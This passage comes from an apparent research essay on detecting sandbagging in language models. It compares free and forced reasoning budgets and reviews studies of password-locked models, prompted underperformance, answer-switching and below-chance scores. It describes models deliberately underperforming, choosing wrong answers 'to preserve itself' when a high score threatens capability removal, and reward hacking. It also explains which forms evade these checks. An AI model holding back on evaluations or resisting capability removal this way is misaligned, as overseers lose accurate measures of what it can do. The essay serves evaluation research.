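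Most benchmarks give every question its own prompt, so position can't matter. The finding applies more directly to long tasks with several parts, such as an audit of a large program, where a model might use most of its budget on the first file. An evaluator who suspects poor rationing can shuffle the parts. If the model always neglects whichever part comes last, the cause is position. If it neglects the same part wherever that part appears, the evaluator should look for the cause in what the part requires.

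A model with poor judgement about when more reasoning helps should stop too early on some tasks and reason too long on others, including tasks it has no chance of solving. A model that withholds effort on one topic should stop early mainly on that topic. Both patterns can produce the same average gap, so the evaluator should compare the chosen budget with the best one within each group of similar tasks.

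### When the forcing helps

Appending "Wait" extends a reasoning trace, but it also hints that something may be wrong. A person who corrects a mistake after a colleague asks "are you sure?" wasn't necessarily being lazy before. If the hint improves the model's answer, the gain reflects that hint as well as any withheld effort.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that inserting one "wait" into a trace from a small distilled DeepSeek model raised the probability of further "wait"s about a hundredfold, an effect the researchers tracked over 20 positions. When they made words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" less likely throughout the trace, responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter with very little loss of accuracy. Much of the extra text after a forced "Wait" may therefore be further hesitation, in which case the number of added tokens would overstate the added reasoning.

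To separate the cue from the tokens, an evaluator can test them in all four combinations. These accuracies continue the invented evaluation in which forcing raised a model from 60% to 68%:

| | No extra tokens | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60% (free run) | 65% (neutral string) |
| "Wait" | 61% (answer at once) | 68% (usual forced continuation) |

The cue alone adds 1 point, the tokens alone add 5, and together they add 8. The remaining 2 points come from using the extra tokens to act on the doubt the cue raises. The evaluator can report a gain of 5 points from further reasoning alone and 8 from further reasoning with a prompt to check.

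To test the cue without extra tokens, the evaluator inserts "Wait", closes the trace immediately and asks for the answer. The cue must not mention a possible answer, because the model might copy it. To test extra tokens without the cue, the evaluator prevents the model from ending its trace and appends text that doesn't imply a mistake, such as "Next,". Appending nothing is a poor control, since it made s1-32B worse. If the evaluator has access to token probabilities, they can also make the end-of-thinking marker less likely from the start, so that the trace runs longer without inserted words.

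The text that asks for an answer also needs a control. Zhou and colleagues cut 160 traces short without asking for a final answer, and the models gave none in 69% of cases. In the rest, the answers with and without the request were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that the wording matters little, but correctness still changed in about one in seven of these cases. Using the same closing text in the free and forced runs removes this difference between them.

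A trained token like the one from Ringel and colleagues, or better context management for an agent, may itself add skill, so this comparison should exclude gains from either.

### Subtracting the ordinary gap

Even with these controls, an evaluator can rarely show that economy, misjudgement and help together explain none of the gap. It is easier to hold them constant. The evaluator measures the gap twice on the same tasks, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that changes the incentive, for example by saying that a high score will lead to the model's withdrawal from use. The difference is

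$$D = G_{\text{incentive}} - G_{\text{neutral}}$$

Suppose the invented model gives these results:

| Prompt | Free runs | Best forced budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| A reason to do badly | 49% | 68% | 19 points |

The difference between the two gaps is 11 points. A habit of stopping early that doesn't depend on the incentive adds the same amount to both gaps, as does any help the model gets from "Wait", so subtracting one gap from the other removes both effects.

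This subtraction works only if the incentive changes neither the best accuracy nor the effect of forcing. In the example, the best accuracy is 68% under both prompts, so the 11 points are the fall in the free runs from 60% to 49%. The forced runs show that more reasoning can recover that loss. If accuracy at the best budget had also fallen by 11 points, to 57%, both gaps would be 8 points and the difference would be zero. That could happen because the incentive confused the model or because the model chose wrong answers however long it reasoned, so a difference of zero doesn't rule out sandbagging.

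Forcing could have a different effect under each prompt if the model uses the extra tokens differently. After "Wait", it might recheck its algebra under the neutral prompt but return to the threat of withdrawal under the other. Reading a sample of the continued traces would show whether this happens. The evaluator should also choose the best budget from the neutral runs and use it for both prompts, since choosing a budget separately for each would make the result more likely to be inflated by chance.

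An evaluation large enough to detect a gap may be too small to detect a change in that gap, because subtracting two estimates makes the result less precise. The neutral gap of 8 points had a standard error of about 2.8 points on 200 tasks. If forcing under the incentive changes 46 answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, the second gap is 19 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the errors in the two gaps are independent, the 95% interval for the 11-point difference runs from about 2.4 to 19.6 points.

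The least obvious problem is that an incentive can change how many tokens are worth using. If a prompt halves the value of a right answer, each token must improve accuracy twice as much to be worth using. In the earlier table, quadrupling the weight on tokens relative to accuracy increased the gap from 1 point to 5, even though the model had no reason to do badly. Researchers can control for this with a third prompt that tells the model the score has no consequences. If the gap is 17 points under that prompt and 19 under the threat, most of the increase comes from indifference, and only 2 points are specific to the threat.

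### Evidence that framing changes effort

The comparison is useful only if a model's effort responds to the stakes described in the prompt. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Motivation in Large Language Models* with five chat models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,305 tasks from coding to creative writing. They began each task with one of ten short texts. One offered a $1,000 reward for success, another threatened the loss of money, and others used praise, guilt or punishment. Two were meant to discourage the model, either by calling the task meaningless or by describing it as probably too difficult for trying hard to make a difference.

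The discouraging texts made every model's responses shorter, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave those responses lower marks for both effort and overall performance. Some of the encouraging texts raised the marks for some models, more often for effort than for overall performance, but many made no significant difference. For every model except Llama 3.1, threatening to take money away had a stronger effect than offering it.

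The texts also affected which tasks the models chose. Given two tasks, they picked the one with the $1,000 reward 81% of the time on average, and the one described as futile 12.5% of the time. Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits of language models may reflect too little effort rather than a lack of ability.

These results support only part of that suggestion. Telling a model there is no point in trying hard is close to instructing it not to, so a model that does less may simply be obeying. The measure of effort is also indirect. GPT-4o's scores for effort and quality had a correlation of 0.81, so it would probably have given a worse answer a lower effort score too. The 1,000-token cap on responses left little room for encouragement to produce longer work. And since the researchers didn't force any model to continue, nobody knows whether more reasoning would have recovered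 the lost quality.

Framing can also change how long a reasoning model thinks, even when the result has no consequences for the model. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with a prompt that stressed caution and one that stressed competence. With the caution prompt, the model's hidden reasoning was longer, and its accuracy improved modestly at high effort. With the competence prompt, its answers were shorter and it made more confident mistakes. The paper interprets this as a change in style, not ability. An evaluator comparing gaps should therefore match the prompts' tone and length as closely as possible, so that they differ only in what happens to the model if it does well.

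## Testing the gap on models known to hold back

All of these comparisons assume that a model which holds back will show a larger gap than one which doesn't. The direct test is to measure the gap in models already known to hold back, but no published study appears to have done this. Researchers have built or prompted many such models for other purposes, and their results suggest that measuring the gap should detect a model that thinks too little but mostly miss one that works out the answer and then reports a different one.

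### Building the known cases

To validate a test for sandbagging, researchers need models they know are holding back. They have to create them, by prompting or training models to underperform. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

A common type of model known to hold back is the password-locked model, which does badly unless a particular string appears in the prompt. Taylor, Black and colleagues trained some from Llama-3.3-70B for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one evaluation, and the difference had to be repeatable and statistically significant. Because the password could not contain any help with the task, the difference measures what the model holds back. An evaluator could compare the effort gap with this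 difference.

Testing the effort gap only on models that hold back isn't enough, because a measure that flagged every model would pass. Taylor and colleagues also made benign models, which had to score within five points of the originals, and supplied a weaker model that everyone knew was honest. The effort gap needs another control, a model trained to be brief, because brevity can also produce a gap.

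### What the curve should look like

Let $K(b)$ be the accuracy of the honest version of a model at forced budget $b$. A model that holds back by thinking less has the same curve but stops earlier on it, so forcing it to continue should raise its accuracy to that of the honest version.

Now suppose that a model reasons normally but replaces a share $s$ of its right answers with wrong ones. On questions with open answers, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, its accuracy is

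$$A(b) = (1-s)\,K(b)$$

If $s$ is close to 1, accuracy stays low at every budget, as it does in a model that lacks the skill. The table applies this to the invented model from earlier, which scores 60% in free runs and 68% at its best budget. The answer-switching model replaces nine in ten of its right answers. All values are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | Free run | Gap |
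|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30 | 45 | 60 | 68 | 60 | 8 |
| Thinks less | 30 | 45 | 60 | 68 | 30 | 38 |
| Switches its answers | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Lacks the skill | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The model that thinks less is easy to distinguish from the others. The gaps in the last two rows differ by only 0.8 points, which is fewer than two tasks out of 200, so no evaluation of ordinary size could tell them apart. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model isn't holding back. The relative gap doesn't help either, because switching answers lowers the scores of the free and forced runs in the same proportion. The relative gap is 11.8% for both the switching model and the honest one.

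For a password-locked model, the evaluator can also calculate how much of the hidden accuracy the forcing recovers:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{locked}}(b^*) - A_{\text{locked}}(\text{free})}{A_{\text{unlocked}}(b^*) - A_{\text{locked}}(\text{free})}$$

Here "unlocked" means given the password, and $b^*$ is the unlocked model's best budget. In the example, $R$ is 38/38, or 100%, for the model that thinks less, and 0.8/62, or about 1%, for the one that switches answers.

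The first prediction assumes that forced reasoning is as productive as free reasoning, which it often isn't. The second assumes that the model switches no matter how early the evaluator cuts the trace. If the model switches only near the end, an earlier cut might yield the right answer.

### Models that skip the reasoning

Tice and Kreer looked for sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model steadily worse, but sandbagging models often improved at first, apparently because the noise disrupted the underperformance before the skill.

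An informal repeat of that experiment tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 350 grade-school word problems. The prompt told the model to be much worse at maths than usual, but still to reason step by step. The model most often skipped the steps and guessed, though in some other responses it did the working and made a single mistake. Accuracy across the noisy versions of the model closely followed how often they skipped the working.

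The effort gap should be best at detecting underperformance in which a model skips the steps. This model has no separate reasoning trace, so an evaluator could not block an end-of-thinking marker, but could write the first line of working and let the model continue. If accuracy recovered, that would be the first evidence for the predicted curve. The experiment restored accuracy with noise rather than extra reasoning, so it did not test this prediction.

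Models also hold back, to a lesser degree, without being told to fail. Researchers wrote two versions of each of 494 medical questions from HealthBench, both asking for the same advice. One version implied that the user had bad intentions, for instance by mentioning fake receipts for charity donations where the other mentioned harmless receipts. Even after the researchers removed refusals and answers that mainly moralised, models scored lower on the malicious versions because their answers were shorter and made fewer points, though the advice they did give was no worse.

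The effects were small and not always consistent, and the researchers aren't sure that they amount to sandbagging, because a model may be partly refusing without saying so and HealthBench tends to reward long answers. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, the same kind of rewriting made no difference to accuracy, except in two Llama models that more often got the answer format wrong. If models hold back by mentioning less, an evaluator who measures the gap only on questions with one right answer will miss it. Blocking the stop on the HealthBench questions would be worth trying, to see whether the missing points appear.

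### Models that reach the answer and report another

Chaudhary (2026) produced the answer-switching form in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*. The models worked in a simulated file system, where one file held the questions and another described the consequences of the score. The model would lose some of its capabilities for a low score in the control condition and for a high score in the other conditions. A simple hand-written warning had almost no effect. After another AI model rewrote the warning over several rounds to make it more persuasive, GPT-4o-mini scored 4.0% on easy multiple-choice arithmetic, compared with 97.8% in the control condition, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 8.3%, compared with 98.2%.

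Chaudhary then examined 2,419 questions that these two models answered correctly in the control condition and wrongly under the rewritten warning. In 99.3% of them, the trace contained signs of strategic underperformance, and replacing it with the control trace restored the right answer. Chaudhary stresses in the abstract that sandbagging also occurs when the trace shows no sign of it, but the detailed results contain only about three such cases.

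Chaudhary's replacement test shows that these models could solve the problems and that their answers followed the text in front of them. It can't establish Chaudhary's stronger conclusion that the stated reasoning caused the wrong answers and that the models were not simply following instructions. The new trace already led to the right answer, so it would have corrected almost any mistake, whatever the cause. Similarly, in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a model that had to answer at once usually copied a planted number from the end of its trace.

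A model's stated intent to underperform is also weak evidence that its score is too low. On MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o-mini's traces showed apparent intent to underperform on 78% of the questions it had got right in the control condition, yet it still answered them correctly. In one case it wrote that it would select B to preserve itself, then submitted the correct answer, A. The 78% may be too high, because the classifier counted traces that showed either strategic behaviour or only awareness of the evaluation.

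Forced continuation probably wouldn't have helped much here. In the pattern Chaudhary describes, the model works out the solution and then decides against it, so it has already made that decision by the time it tries to stop. Forced truncation might work better. If the evaluator cut the trace after the solution and before the decision, the curve would rise, peak below the chosen budget and then fall. Harmful overthinking produces the same shape, so the evaluator would have to make the same cuts in the control condition. A fall that appeared only when a high score had bad consequences for the model would be hard to attribute to ordinary overthinking.

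### Restoring the skill by other means

When the gap is small and the score is low, the evaluator needs another way to test whether the model has the skill. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored all of their sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the benign models too. In a blinded exercise, investigators used such training to catch an underperformer they had previously missed, but they still misjudged three of the five models. Forced continuation can also improve honest models, so the incentive comparison subtracts a neutral gap.

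Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Their models also learned the underperformance directly and could underperform without reasoning about it in a trace, so extra thinking might have little effect on them. The whole project included only ten models, so the researchers could not estimate any method's false alarm rate.

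*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* extends this kind of test to harder problems in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Although the sources of supervision could not fully check the work, the researchers reliably recovered the hidden performance when they combined fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* points out that narrow fine-tuning may create a more superficial habit of holding back than a model would develop by itself, and that the tasks were short and single-step.

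Another approach changes the model's internal state while it runs. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) created sandbagging models by prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations of chosen material. They argue that early layers encode the intention to underperform along one direction in the model's internal state, and that a later layer uses it to determine the answer. When they reset that direction to its honest value at one intermediate layer, all three of their models recovered their full capability.

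This could separate the last two rows of the table, because a model that lacks the skill has nothing to recover. It requires access to the model's internals and an example of its honest state. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and the researchers knew what they had installed in each one.

### Scoring below chance

Neuropsychologists check multiple-choice tests for scores too far below chance to come from ignorance. The same check can be applied to models, and it needs neither a forced budget nor access to the trace. Cacioli notes that such scores are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests instead of relying on this one.

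Cacioli's small models never fell below chance when told to underperform. The questions had ten options, and the models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. Two of the three largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, gave many more wrong answers, but it did so by favouring the middle of the list, choosing E on 31.8% of the questions and F on 26.1%. On physics questions whose right answer was E, telling it to do badly raised its accuracy by 32.7 points. When told instead to pick the least likely answer, the other two models scored as low as 2.4%, so they were able to avoid right answers but didn't take "underperform" to mean that.

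Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options so that every letter had different content. This tested whether the wrong options in the middle of each list just happened to be tempting. Llama-3-8B still chose E about half of the time. It was right on 72.1% of the questions when the correct answer was at E and on 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it answered honestly. The main test, which Cacioli had fixed in advance, was inconclusive because the model gave the same letter before and after rotation on only 37.3% of the questions, below the 50% threshold. The overall preference for certain positions is clear, but the evidence comes from one model.

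The 4.3% also shows how a position habit can imitate avoidance. An evaluator who looked only at questions with the answer at A would see a score below the 10% expected from guessing, although the model was hardly looking at the content. Let $p_c$ be the share of questions whose right answer is option $c$. If a model's choice of letter doesn't depend on which answer is right, its expected accuracy must satisfy

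$$\min_c p_c \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] \;\le\; \max_c p_c$$

The floor is therefore the share of questions whose answer is the least common correct letter, and a score must be clearly below it to count as evidence of avoidance.

Large models can score below that floor. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer at a given percentage of their ability on 250 four-option questions, where the floor was 23.7%. Claude scored 98.0% when asked for 60%, but 22.4% when asked for 40%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. When asked for 20%, it scored 1.2%, or three questions right. Gemini also scored 1.2% when asked for 30%. A model that simply didn't know the answers would not score so badly.

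Chaudhary's arithmetic results probably belong here too. If all of the questions had four options, like the example in the paper, scores of 4.0% and 8.3% are far below the 25% expected by chance. The below-chance test can evidently work on models that identify the right answer before choosing another. It can prove that a model avoided right answers but not why, since Gan and colleagues' models were following instructions. A score above chance neither proves avoidance nor rules it out.

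The below-chance test and the effort gap detect different behaviors. A model that thinks too little and guesses will score near chance, so the below-chance test does not flag it, but its effort gap should be large. A model that reliably avoids right answers may score far below chance but has hardly any gap.

Forcing budgets could make the below-chance test stronger. Let $q(b)$ be the share of questions that a model has solved by budget $b$, and suppose it guesses the rest among $k$ options. An honest model scores $q + (1-q)/k$, while one that always avoids the answers it has solved scores only

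$$A(b) = \frac{1-q(b)}{k}$$

With four options, if more reasoning raises $q$ from 20% to 80%, honest accuracy rises from 40% to 85%, while the avoider's accuracy falls from 20% to 5% because it finds more correct answers to avoid. A model that lacks the skill stays at 25%. Partial knowledge lowers the avoider's accuracy further than this formula predicts. One of Cacioli's models, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 33.8% on physics honestly and 3.0% when told to pick the least likely option, where the formula gives 7.4%. But a model that avoids only some of its answers can have a flat curve near chance, so this version of the test can't rule out withheld effort either.

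### The missing experiment

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) is the closest precedent for the whole approach, though it tests for reward hacking rather than sandbagging. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward through a loophole without solving the task. The method cuts the reasoning trace at a series of points, forces an answer at each, and records how early the model can earn the reward. A model that uses a loophole needs little of its reasoning, so the area under its curve of reward against trace length is large. On mathematics, the method detected hacking over 65% better than the strongest monitor the researchers tried, a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces. A curve of forced answers can therefore reveal a hidden behaviour, at least when the behaviour changes how much reasoning the model needs.

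To test the effort gap in the same way, researchers could run this experiment:

1. Choose several open-weight reasoning models. From each, train one version that stops thinking early and one that switches its answers, both with a password that restores normal behaviour.
2. Add three controls for each model: the honest original, a version trained to be brief on every task, and a smaller model from the same family.
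3. Confirm that the password raises accuracy by at least 10 points, as Taylor and colleagues required.
4. Run every version freely, then at a half, one, two and four times the honest original's average length. Force continuation with a neutral string, and cut traces short with the same closing text everywhere.
5. Use both open-answer and four-option questions, and shuffle the options.
6. Choose the best budget on one half of the tasks and calculate each version's gap on the other half.
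7. Set the threshold for suspicion on some of the models and test it on the rest, with analysts who don't know which version is which.

The passwords establish which models hold back, but not which of their wrong answers are deliberate. *Propensities Please* (2026) offers a rule for identifying those answers. In its test, a model reads in its prompt that it has answered ten questions correctly and that one more right answer will lead to the removal of some of its capabilities. The researchers count an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a second model, reading the whole transcript, finds that the error was deliberate. This rule suits models that switch answers, but it would undercount sandbagging by models that think less, because a model can stop early without writing why.

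The researchers should report results separately for the two kinds of underperformer, because a single detection rate would depend mainly on how many of each they had built. A simple summary is the probability that a randomly chosen underperformer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen control, where 50% means the gap doesn't help tell them apart. If the predictions are right, that probability should be near 100% for early stoppers against honest originals and no higher than 50% for answer switchers.

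Early stoppers are hardest to distinguish from the versions trained to be brief, because both stop too soon and both should recover when forced to continue. The gap alone may well fail to separate them. Repeating the runs with the incentive comparison would help only if the early stoppers respond to the incentive, so at least some of them should hold back when a prompt gives them a reason to, rather than when a password is absent.

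The number of models matters more here than the number of questions. If none of 20 control models produces a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 control models with no false alarms.

A pilot could be much smaller. Taylor and colleagues have released their models, but these aren't ideal because Llama-3.3-70B has no end-of-thinking marker to block. One open reasoning model would be enough, tested with a neutral prompt and with a prompt that gives the model a reason to avoid a high score. If the second prompt shortened the model's reasoning and forced continuation restored its accuracy, that would be the first direct evidence that the effort gap can detect a model holding back.
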